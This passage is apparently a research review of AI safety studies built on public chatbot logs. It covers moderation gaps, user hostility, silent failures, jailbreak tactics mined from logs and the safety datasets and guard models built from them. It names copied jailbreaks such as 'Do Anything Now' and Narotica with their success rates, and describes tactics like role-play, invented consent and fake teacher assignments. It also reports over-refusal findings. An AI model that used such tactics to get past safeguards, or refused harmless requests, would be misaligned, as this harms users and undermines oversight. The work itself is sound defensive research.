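Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful messages that OpenAI's program had missed. In one, a user asked how to get away with killing a neighbour by giving the model a sentence to complete. Another user wrote a racist joke as a few lines of code.

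The team responded by training a version of Vicuna for moderation. They took the 1,000 most strongly flagged messages in each of OpenAI's five categories, so that sexual content would not dominate. They added 1,000 ordinary messages and used GPT-4 to write an explanation of each label. They also added 3,000 ShareGPT conversations for variety. The resulting model generates an explanation before it outputs a category.

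They tested it on 110 messages they had labelled by hand. They measured micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories before calculating F1. GPT-4 scored 0.71, the new moderator 0.65, the latest version of OpenAI's program 0.36, and Vicuna without the extra training 0.35. When the instructions included one worked example, the moderator scored 0.70 and GPT-4 0.69. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero because it refused nearly every request to classify a message, apparently because of the messages' content.

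A small model that nearly matches GPT-4 would be useful to anyone who does not want to send users' messages to another company. But the test is weak evidence of whether the small model is better than OpenAI's program on ordinary traffic. The researchers chose the messages because an earlier version of that program failed to flag them, which put its successor at a disadvantage. Only 25 of the messages were harmless, whereas in a real log harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones and false alarms matter much more. The test is also so small that the gap between 0.65 and 0.71 could be due to a few messages.

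### Requests for help with hacking

Another way to find what a toxicity classifier misses is to search by subject. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the public version of WildChat-4.8M for questions about digital security and privacy, so anything harmful they found had passed the toxicity filter.

Researchers took the prompts from 1.6 million English conversations and removed duplicates, those longer than 7,000 characters and those with certain jailbreak openings. This left 1.7 million prompts. Two language models then judged whether each prompt concerned security or privacy, using the researchers' criteria, and GPT-5.2 broke ties. The models picked out 14,727 prompts, less than 1% of those they judged.

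This method had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.86 on 500 prompts that two researchers labelled by hand. The team used keywords to find enough relevant prompts for this check, so recall may be lower for prompts without security vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues read 450 of the prompts, 50 from each of nine categories, and judged that 31 of them (6.9%) were requests for help with attacks or exploits. One user wanted a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Another told the chatbot to act as a security consultant and list 100 ways to attack the Chrome browser, supposedly to fix them. Others wanted to secretly collect information about a contact or run programs as an administrator without permission. Some requests were much milder, such as a question about how to open a private browser window on a computer where an employer had disabled private browsing.

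The 6.9% doesn't apply to all 14,727 prompts, because the team sampled equally from categories that ranged from 336 to 4,847 prompts. It is also probably too low for WildChat as a whole, since the team started from the filtered version and removed jailbreaks. But it does show that someone looking for cybercrime should search the "non-toxic" conversations as well as the flagged ones.

Finding these prompts is easier than deciding which are dangerous. Kim and colleagues note that attackers and defenders often ask for the same things in similar words. The person who wanted a botnet may have been a student, and one message isn't enough to tell. A filter strict enough to block every attacker would also block many people trying to protect themselves.

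A bad answer to an honest question can also harm people. The team put 270 requests for security advice to five current models, ten times each, and had three models grade the answers out of 10. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7, the level for a good answer, on 98% of the prompts, while Llama 4 did so on 47%. Llama 4 also misread "dox", which means publishing someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline. Toxicity classifiers aren't designed to flag such an answer.

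### Hostility towards the chatbot

A flag on a user's message doesn't show whether the user is attacking the chatbot or asking it to produce something offensive. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* tried to distinguish these cases in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers listed phrases that suggest insults, threats, jailbreaks and other pressure on the model, then compared the list's matches with the flags from OpenAI's program.

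The phrase list matched 2.12% of almost 1.5 million user messages, OpenAI's program flagged 3.65%, and at least one of them picked out 4.96%. For a closer comparison, the researchers also compared the phrase list with OpenAI's harassment and hate flags alone. In that comparison, only 7% of the messages picked out by either method were picked out by both. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.12.

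Neither method was good at finding real hostility. Claude Opus 4.8 checked samples of the phrase list's matches and judged 82% of the jailbreak matches correct, but only 12% of the swearing matches, since people also swear in stories and pasted text. It then checked 223 messages that OpenAI's program had flagged for harassment or hate but the phrase list had not matched. Only 8% were aimed at the chatbot. Many of the others asked the model to pretend to belong to a particular group and say something toxic.

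After correcting for these false alarms, the researchers estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreat the chatbot. That figure covers only messages that one of the methods picked out. A full estimate needs another term:

share of all messages = (share flagged × precision) + (share not flagged × miss rate)

The miss rate is the share of unflagged messages that are hostile. One researcher read 29 unflagged messages and found four that should have counted as hostile, or 14%. Since about 95% of messages were unflagged, that rate would add 13 percentage points to an estimate of less than 1%. This figure is unreliable because the 29 messages came from one part of the dataset and three of the four hostile ones were templates that may appear many times. Even so, unflagged messages could add so much to the estimate that checking a large random sample of them would be more valuable than further work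 on the flagged ones.

The study also found that jailbreaks and demands were most common in the first message of a conversation, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second. Insults and threats became more common as conversations went on, which suggests growing frustration. Some models received 13 times as much harassment as others, but most of that difference was already there in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so people who wanted to be abusive seem to have picked certain models.

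Users were also more likely to turn hostile after the model apologised. The phrase list matched 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of other follow-up messages. The researchers suggest that models apologise without fixing the problem, which annoys people. Another explanation is that models apologise when a conversation is already going badly. The link weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for hostility in the user's previous message. Measuring how much the apologies themselves contribute would require an experiment.

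### Failures that users do not mention

The largest group of problems may be ordinary answers that are wrong or miss the point. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat's first release. They excluded jailbreak attempts, sexual requests and conversations in which the chatbot refused at once, and concluded that something had gone wrong in 63% of the rest.

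Potts and Sudhof call 79% of those failures invisible because the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible, for example because the user complained, and 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves after a poor answer. In the "silent mismatch", the chatbot answers a different question from the one the user meant, and in the "confidence trap", the user accepts a wrong answer because the chatbot sounds sure of it.

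Language models did the labelling in two stages. Three models first marked each conversation for 63 small signs, such as a user expressing frustration or a chatbot changing the subject. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of those signs, without seeing the conversation, to decide whether it had failed. When GPT-5.4 did the same job on 10,000 conversations, the two models agreed 94% of the time on whether and how a conversation had failed, compared with 86% when they judged the full text.

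The two models could agree on a label and both be wrong, because they worked from the same summary and any mistake in it would affect both labels. The researchers read some conversations while designing the categories, but they do not compare the final labels with human labels, so the 63% is best treated as a rough estimate.

A simpler problem with the 79% figure is that about 63% of the conversations consist of a single question and answer, so the user has no later message in which to complain. Potts and Sudhof found that the share of invisible failures fell to 50% in longer conversations. That is still high, but complaints are a much better guide in these conversations than the main figure suggests.

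Newer models fail less often. The researchers took 2,000 single-question conversations and had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same questions. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was inevitable because there was no user to respond to the new answers.

Many of these failures are only a nuisance, such as a poem in the wrong style, but others could be serious, such as a confident mistake about the dose of a medicine. The labels record the subject of each conversation but not how much damage the mistake could do, so a safety researcher would still have to pick out the dangerous errors.

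## Extracting jailbreak tactics from users' own attempts

A moderation classifier can flag a conversation in which someone asked for something harmful, but its score doesn't show how the person tried to get past the model's refusal. To study this, some researchers counted how often well-known jailbreaks appear in the logs, while others used a language model to identify the tactics in thousands of prompts. The logs contain a wide range of tactics, but those researchers have extracted come from 2023 and early 2024. Many newer models resist the jailbreaks from that period.

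### Copied jailbreaks in WildChat

Many WildChat users copied their jailbreaks from the internet. Zhao and colleagues found prompts in the logs that were identical to ones circulating online, and they counted the seven most common.

| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
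| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

"Success" here means that Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation program flagged the chatbot's reply. This measure favours prompts for sexual content, such as Narotica, because the classifiers easily recognise such content. "Do Anything Now" can be used with any request, so the classifiers may have missed some replies that helped with crimes. Those attempts would count as failures, as would a harmless question that somebody added just to see what the chatbot would do. The 16% success rate therefore doesn't show that "Do Anything Now" was the worst of the seven at getting past refusals.

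The rates also depend on when people used each prompt. Flagged replies became much rarer after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, so a jailbreak that was popular that spring would look more effective than one that spread in the autumn.

A company can block exact copies of known jailbreaks by checking each message against a list. This fails when users reword the prompt, so researchers also want to know which tactics different jailbreaks share.

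### Attempts on the LMSYS website

Zheng and colleagues counted jailbreak attempts and successes for seven of the models on their website. They counted a conversation as an attempt if OpenAI's program flagged a user's message, and as a success if it flagged a reply.

| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 6,721 | 95 |
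| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 85 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 30 |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 6 |

These counts include much more than jailbreaks. A conversation in which someone simply asked Vicuna for an explicit story and got one counts as a successful attempt, even though Vicuna had no safety training to get around. The counts also include repeated prompts, which may explain why 23% of Vicuna-33B's conversations were attempts, compared with 3% of Vicuna-13B's. The last column is only a rough guide because the program may flag a reply in a conversation where it flagged none of the user's messages.

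For a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues sent the same prompts to six models. They used 50 jailbreak conversations, the top five attempts against each of ten models, and again counted an attempt as successful if OpenAI's program flagged the reply. The success rate was 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% for Claude-2, 34% for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, 66% for Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca-13B.

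The test is too small to rank similar models. Llama-2 and Claude-2 differed by one reply, and a rate of 34% on 50 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 48%. The test does separate the models that had safety training from Vicuna and Alpaca, which had none. All six models date from 2023 and have long been obsolete.

### How WildTeaming separated tactics from requests

WildTeaming is a method for finding jailbreak tactics in chatbot logs and combining them into new test prompts. Researchers at the University of Washington, two other universities and Ai2 applied it to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024).

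The method depends on separating the request from the tactics, and one prompt can contain several tactics. For example, someone who wants an insulting poem about a classmate might combine two tactics by asking for it as a villain's speech in a play and claiming that a teacher set the task.

The researchers began with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's program had flagged either the prompt or the reply. They included flagged replies because the program sometimes misses subtly worded harmful prompts.

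Many of the prompts were direct requests with no jailbreak. To filter these out, the researchers sent every prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept a prompt only if the guard model Llama Guard judged the answer harmful. Even light safety training should make a model refuse most direct requests, so the remaining 16,854 prompts (7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat) were more likely to contain a jailbreak.

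The researchers then read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. They gave GPT-4 each of the 16,854 prompts and had it write out the plain request and list the tactics, including any that were not among the 35. For each tactic, GPT-4 had to quote the relevant passage and explain why the tactic applied. It also had to define any new tactic.

GPT-4 sometimes gave the same tactic very different names, so the researchers used a program to cluster tactics whose definitions had similar meanings, with a similarity threshold of 0.75. This grouped 105,438 mentions of tactics into 5,688 clusters. Some tactics involve style or formatting, and others involve the type of writing or the situation the user describes. The researchers say nobody had systematically documented several of them, such as presenting the harmful content as humour.

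The number of clusters depends on the threshold. Requiring definitions to be more alike would have produced more clusters from the same prompts.

The results for the two datasets suggest that some clusters are too narrow. The paper counts 2,526 clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 3,903 in WildChat and 5,688 in the two combined. If the clusters stayed the same when the team combined the datasets, only about 13% of them appear in both. A larger overlap would be expected because, although the two sites had different users, people on both were copying jailbreaks they found online. Some tactics probably ended up in several clusters because GPT-4 defined them in slightly different ways.

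The selection process also affected which tactics the researchers could find. OpenAI's program mostly flags sexual content, so tactics for getting erotica are probably over-represented, while tactics for getting help with fraud are probably rare. The researchers also used only single-turn conversations, which left out people who worked towards a harmful request gradually.

The filter may also have removed some of the most elaborate jailbreaks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found in *JailMeter* (2026) that small models sometimes resist a complicated jailbreak only because they can't follow its instructions. Tulu2-7B is a small model, so the filter would have removed a prompt that was too complicated for it to follow, even if the prompt worked on GPT-4.

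### Whether users' tactics are more diverse

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* concludes that users' prompts contain a wider range of tactics than other sources. The researchers ran the same GPT-4 analysis on existing collections of jailbreaks, the output of automated attack methods and public safety training data. The user prompts produced by far the most clusters of tactics, but there were also far more user prompts to analyze.

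An equal number of prompts from each source would give a fairer comparison. The paper doesn't provide one, but it is possible to calculate a minimum for the user prompts. As a sample grows, each extra prompt adds fewer new clusters on average, because more of its tactics are already in the sample. A random tenth of the prompts should therefore contain at least a tenth of the clusters. In general, if *N* prompts contain *S* clusters, a random sample of *n* prompts should contain on average at least

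*S* × *n* / *N*

The table's last column gives this minimum for a sample of user prompts the same size as each comparison set. For DAN, a collection named after "Do Anything Now", the minimum is 5,688 × 666 / 16,854, or about 225.

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Minimum for as many user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts from both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | |
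| DAN (jailbreak collection) | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 225 |
| TrustLLM (jailbreak collection) | 1,400 | 3.24 | 280 | 472 |
| PAIR (automated attack) | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 135 |
| TAP (automated attack) | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 134 |
| PAP (automated attack) | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 134 |
| HH-RLHF (training data) | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 169 |
| Safety-Tuned Llamas (training data) | 500 | 1.82 | 66 | 169 |
| Safe-RLHF (training data) | 500 | 2.07 | 84 | 169 |

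Even the minimum is higher than the actual number of clusters for TrustLLM, PAP and all three training sets, so the claim of greater diversity holds for these. The real figure for users is probably well above the minimum, because common tactics recur in a large sample, but the published totals don't show whether it also exceeds the figures for DAN, PAIR and TAP. Repeatedly drawing 666 user prompts at random and counting the clusters in each sample could settle this.

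The DAN prompts also contain slightly more tactics each than the logged prompts do. People outside research wrote both sets, so this difference doesn't show that researchers' prompts use more tactics. People who post a jailbreak online for others to use, as the DAN writers did, may have spent longer on it than someone typing into a chatbot once.

The counts per prompt also need a baseline. GPT-4 found about two tactics per prompt even in the training sets, which the paper criticises for containing too few jailbreaks. A model instructed to look for tactics may find them in fairly ordinary requests. The difference between two and six is still large, and work outside the logs also suggests that people combine tactics. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which most participants' conversations used more than one technique.

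WildTeaming also tested whether the tactics could expose weaknesses in models. It had a language model rewrite 159 harmful requests from HarmBench using random selections of users' tactics, and compared the results with those of PAIR, a method in which a model keeps revising a request until the target answers it. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded at least once on 79.9% of requests and PAIR on 78.6%.

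WildTeaming was much better than PAIR at finding several different jailbreaks for the same request. The researchers gave each method 30 tries and measured how often it found at least one successful jailbreak, at least two different ones, and so on up to five. The average of these five rates was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR. Developers trying to fix a model's weaknesses learn more from several different jailbreaks than from variations on the same one.

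This comparison doesn't show that the tactics worked better because real users had written them. WildTeaming draws a new selection from thousands of tactics for each try, while PAIR keeps revising its earlier attempts, so WildTeaming's results would vary more regardless of where its tactics came from. Running WildTeaming again with tactics from the DAN collection or tactics invented by a model would show how much the users contributed. The researchers also used WildTeaming to produce WildJailbreak, a large set of prompts for safety training.

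### How complex users' jailbreaks are

If users' jailbreaks were becoming steadily more sophisticated, defences based on old logs would quickly lose their value. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for signs of this in 2.2 million conversations. Most came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and others came from ShareGPT and two red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

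They sorted the conversations with toxicity scores, mostly from Detoxify. They called a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's text scored above 0.5, and an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. They then analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations, chosen to balance the six sources and three types of conversation as far as possible.

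The team measured the complexity of users' messages in a dozen ways, including their length, the variety of their vocabulary, how easy they were to read and how well a language model could predict each word. To compare the groups, they used Cliff's delta. If *X* is the score of a random jailbreak and *Y* is the score of a random ordinary conversation, then

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every jailbreak scores higher than every ordinary conversation. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, meaning that a random successful jailbreak was longer than a random ordinary conversation about 60% of the time. Successful jailbreaks also had a slightly less varied vocabulary.

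Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that the idea of an endless arms race is mistaken. Their evidence is too weak to support this, mainly because of how they define a jailbreak. Under their definition, someone who asks a chatbot for an explicit story in plain words and gets one is a successful jailbreaker, while someone who uses an elaborate story to get instructions for a crime is an ordinary user if the conversation contains no offensive language. The study mostly shows that toxic conversations are about as complex as other conversations.

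The measures are also poor indicators of how clever a jailbreak is. A short message in everyday words can combine several tactics, so these results are compatible with WildTeaming's average of six tactics per prompt. WildTeaming also examined a much smaller group of prompts, which had already drawn a harmful answer from a model with some safety training.

Even if users' jailbreaks were simple, people may have had no reason to make them more complicated. Users usually didn't need a jailbreak for Vicuna, and WildChat users could copy someone else's. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary people then copy. Their evidence that complexity stayed stable over time comes only from WildChat, whose first release ends in May 2024.

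### Whether old jailbreaks work on newer models

Jailbreaks changed fairly slowly in 2023. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December of that year, mostly from websites where people shared them. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

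Retraining the detector every week on its own earlier decisions, without new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones closely enough for the detector to recognise most of them. To find completely new ones, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that separates a suspected jailbreak from its request, tries it with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This tool missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some that the detector had not.

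The study used WildChat only as a source of harmless prompts and describes it as limited to benign conversations. But Zhao and colleagues had counted thousands of copied jailbreaks in WildChat, so any that were in the harmless sample would have had the wrong label. The measured changes also partly reflect votes on a jailbreak-sharing site, because the team used those votes to estimate each prompt's daily popularity.

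Huang and colleagues tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that success rates generally fell with each generation. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model interpreted the harmful request correctly and answered it completely. This is much stricter than the tests on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which counted any flagged reply as a success.

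Far fewer jailbreaks succeed under the stricter definition. To test ways of scoring jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues labelled 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that contained no obvious refusal. Their published scores imply that 73 of these, or 22%, were complete answers to the harmful request. In the others, the model may have gone along with the jailbreak but given a vague or irrelevant answer.

The clearest evidence that older kinds of jailbreak still matter comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then with known jailbreaks applied. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and templates, the family that includes Narotica and "Do Anything Now", were among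 the most effective.

The results varied widely around this average. For the three smaller models, the share of unsafe replies rose by about 21 percentage points. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. These models may have learned to refuse when they recognise a jailbreak.

The type of request also mattered. For violent crime, the unsafe share rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, while for sexual content it fell from 20.3% to 17.7%. Most of the copied jailbreaks in WildChat were meant to elicit sexual content, for which the benchmark's jailbreaks gave no overall advantage.

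These percentages are uncertain because the program that judged the replies made many mistakes. On a set of replies that people had labelled, it flagged 37.9% of the safe ones and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the whole benchmark, but it flagged only 18.7%, so the rates can't apply there. The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than most. There is therefore no simple way to correct the results, but Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough to compare models.

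Among closed models, resistance to jailbreaks varies by company. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports many jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whether the attacker adapts also matters. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 for resistance to direct jailbreaks and to PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each failure.

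| Model | Direct jailbreaks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |

PAIR reveals a large difference in safety between Grok 4.1 and Claude-4.5 that a fixed list of jailbreaks would miss. A list copied from WildChat would probably have the same weakness. Developers can still use such a list to check that a new model hasn't become vulnerable to old jailbreaks again, but passing doesn't show that the model can withstand someone who keeps trying.

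The logs could also show how users changed tactics after a refusal. Some users reworded the request in the same conversation, and in WildChat a researcher can look for later attempts from the same hashed IP address. WildTeaming's single-turn prompts leave out rewording within a conversation, so its clusters show which tactics people used but not how they changed them when one failed.

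## Turning logged conversations into safety training data and guard models

To train safer models, developers can add users' prompts from chatbot logs to a training set, or they can take only the jailbreak tactics and have a model write new prompts with them. Reusing the prompts keeps what people typed, including any personal details that the publishers failed to remove. Writing new ones gives developers as many examples as they want without copying anybody's messages, but those examples are less like what users type.

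### WildJailbreak: new prompts from users' tactics

The WildTeaming researchers mined jailbreak tactics from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and used them to build WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts, each paired with a reply for a model to learn from. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* describes four types of prompt in the set.

| Type | Pairs | Prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote a plain request in one of 13 risk categories | refusal |
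| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote a safe request that looks harmful or touches on a sensitive subject | helpful answer |
| Jailbreak, harmful | 82,728 | a model rewrote a direct harmful request using users' tactics | refusal |
| Jailbreak-style, harmless | 78,706 | a model rewrote a direct harmless request in the same way | helpful answer |

To make a jailbreak, the researchers picked two to seven tactics at random and had GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, use them to rewrite a direct request. Two filters removed rewrites of harmful requests that had gone off topic or were no longer harmful. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. One harmful example asks for a woman's private therapy records, claims that she has agreed to take part in memory research, and provides column headings for a spreadsheet that the model should fill in. A harmless example asks, in a mock secret code, why left-handed people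 face discrimination in some jobs.

WildTeaming takes only tactics from users, and these reach the dataset as GPT-4's summaries of what users did. For example, if someone asked a chatbot for an explicit story and told it to put a content warning first, WildTeaming would keep the idea of the content warning but discard the story, the person's wording and anything they tried next. A model may then combine the warning with four tactics from other people in a request for stolen medical records.

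WildJailbreak therefore preserves the range of tricks, but it can't show which ones people use most, which they combine, or what they want when they use them. The researchers acknowledge that its prompts "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries" and may carry the style of the models that wrote them.

This loss of realism has some advantages for training. Most of the users' flagged requests were sexual, while GPT-4's requests covered 13 kinds of risk, so a model trained on WildJailbreak learns to resist the same tricks in many more settings. Users also give up less privacy, because a tactic such as adding a content warning doesn't identify anyone.

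### What training on WildJailbreak achieved in 2024

The researchers tested the dataset on Llama-2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They started with Tulu2Mix, a general collection of about 300,000 instruction-following examples. They removed its refusals, because some went on to answer anyway, and added 50,000 examples of each WildJailbreak type. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on parts of WildJailbreak or on none of it.

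The first three columns of results show the attack success rate. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, and the DAN prompts are jailbreaks that people shared online. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

| Training data | HarmBench | DAN jailbreaks | WildJailbreak's own test | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
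| Tulu2Mix without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| … plus older public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| … plus all four WildJailbreak types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| … plus direct prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| … plus jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| … plus harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

Adding all of WildJailbreak to Tulu2Mix cut attack success from 20.8% to 3.1% on HarmBench and from 49.7% to 14.0% on the DAN prompts. The model also scored slightly higher on two tests of general conversation, so the extra safety did not reduce its general usefulness.

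The rows for direct and jailbreak-style prompts show what the users' tactics contributed. Training on direct prompts, which weren't based on those tactics, was enough to bring HarmBench down to 1.9%, but the model still answered 43.7% of the DAN jailbreaks. Training on prompts built on users' tactics brought that figure down to 16.0% or less. This is good evidence that training on jailbreaks helps against jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that the tactics had to come from real users, since the researchers did not train a model on tactics from any other source.

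Training on harmful examples alone made the model refuse 54.4% of the 250 harmless jailbreak-like prompts in the test. The same model refused only 10.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are short and direct, compared with 9.6% for the original Tulu2Mix. A developer who measured over-refusal only with XSTest would have missed the high refusal rate on jailbreak-like prompts.

The harmless examples also seem to have made the model safer, which is more surprising. The model trained only on harmful prompts answered 36.7% of the DAN jailbreaks, while the model trained on all four types answered 14.0%. One explanation is that, without harmless examples, the model learned to refuse prompts written in WildJailbreak's wordy style, which the DAN prompts don't share. With harmful and harmless prompts in the same style, it would have had to tell them apart by what they requested.

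WildJailbreak's own test contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. The same models produced the test and training prompts by combining tactics from the same list, so a model that has learned the style of the training prompts should do well on the test. Attack success fell by 97% on this test, compared with 72% on the DAN prompts. The smaller figure is a better guide to how well the model would resist jailbreaks from other sources. Even the DAN prompts are not completely independent of the training data, because WildChat's users had pasted in "Do Anything Now" thousands of times and some of its tactics probably ended up in the list.

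The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made a clear difference, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to score above 95% on a combined measure of refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Public logs could not easily supply that many hand-checked jailbreaks, which is the main practical argument for having models write them.

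### WildGuardMix: a small share of real prompts

Guard models also need training data. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a guard model that judges separately whether a prompt is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The third judgement is necessary for measuring over-refusal. A reply that refuses a harmless question is itself harmless, so a guard model that checks only for harm would not flag it.

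The WildGuardMix dataset has 86,759 training items. Of these, 1,888 (about 2%) are prompts that users typed, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, half labelled harmful and half harmless. Another 47% or so are prompts that models wrote using tactics WildTeaming found in chat logs, some with replies. Most of the rest are direct prompts written by models, and 9,491 are prompts from older datasets that people wrote for safety research.

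The users' prompts also have the least reliable labels. Rao and colleagues labelled many of the model-written items with GPT-4 and compared 500 of those labels with human judgements, which agreed 92% of the time on whether the prompt was harmful. They labelled the users' prompts with OpenAI's moderation program and did not check those labels against human judgements. At the error rates the ToxicChat team measured for that program, roughly 150 of the 944 "harmful" prompts would be harmless and 60 of the 944 "harmless" ones would be toxic. The true numbers could be quite different, because most of ToxicChat's messages come from a two-week period on one website.

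Even so, the 1,888 prompts had a large effect on one test. When Rao and colleagues retrained the guard model without them, its F1 score (out of 100) on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. Its average over five public benchmarks fell by only 2.2 points, almost all of which came from ToxicChat. On WildGuardMix's own test set, which contains no users' prompts, the score fell only from 88.9 to 88.7.

This is the best evidence in these studies that real prompts, even very few of them, improve a guard model in ways that model-written prompts don't. But ToxicChat comes from the same website as LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the two collections cover some of the same weeks, so part of the gain may come from recognising that site's users and the templates they copied. A test on conversations from another chatbot would show how much of the gain carries over.

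The finished guard model was much better at spotting jailbreaks than earlier open ones. On the jailbreak-style prompts in its own test set, it scored 85.5, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4 and 46.1 for Meta's Llama Guard 2. Rao and colleagues also used it to screen conversations with Tulu 2, a small chatbot, on WildJailbreak's test prompts. Attack success fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.4%. Llama Guard 2 reduced attack success only to 53.1%.

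Both tests favour WildGuard over Llama Guard 2, because WildGuard's training set includes tens of thousands of items made with the same tactics as the test prompts, and Llama Guard 2's includes none. The 2.4% is evidence that a guard model can learn to recognise WildTeaming's jailbreaks, but an attacker who invents a new kind would probably succeed more often.

### ExpGuard: more real prompts, but mostly about sex

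Choi and colleagues used far more of the logs in ExpGuard, their guard model for finance, medicine and law. They kept English prompts of limited length and drew 5,345 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,680 from WildChat, balanced between harmful and harmless according to OpenAI's moderation labels. Three language models from different companies sorted every prompt into one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful", and the team kept only the prompts on which at least two models agreed. They left the LMSYS prompts out of the released dataset, as the LMSYS-Chat-1M licence requires.

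After this second round of labelling, the training set had 8,859 real-world prompts, apparently including 270 jailbreaks that people had shared online. The models judged only 3,135 of the prompts harmful. If half of the original sample had been flagged, at least three in ten flagged prompts were judged harmless or dropped. Checking the labels with several models is clearly better than relying on the moderation program alone, although the models could still make the same mistakes as each other.

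Of the 3,135 harmful prompts, 2,077 were sexual and 569 were hateful, but only 50 concerned fraud, 13 concerned drugs and 2 concerned illegal weapons. To train the guard model to recognize financial crime, Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write more than 6,000 examples of fraud based on technical terms from Wikipedia. One asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations, where a haircut is a reduction that allows for risk.

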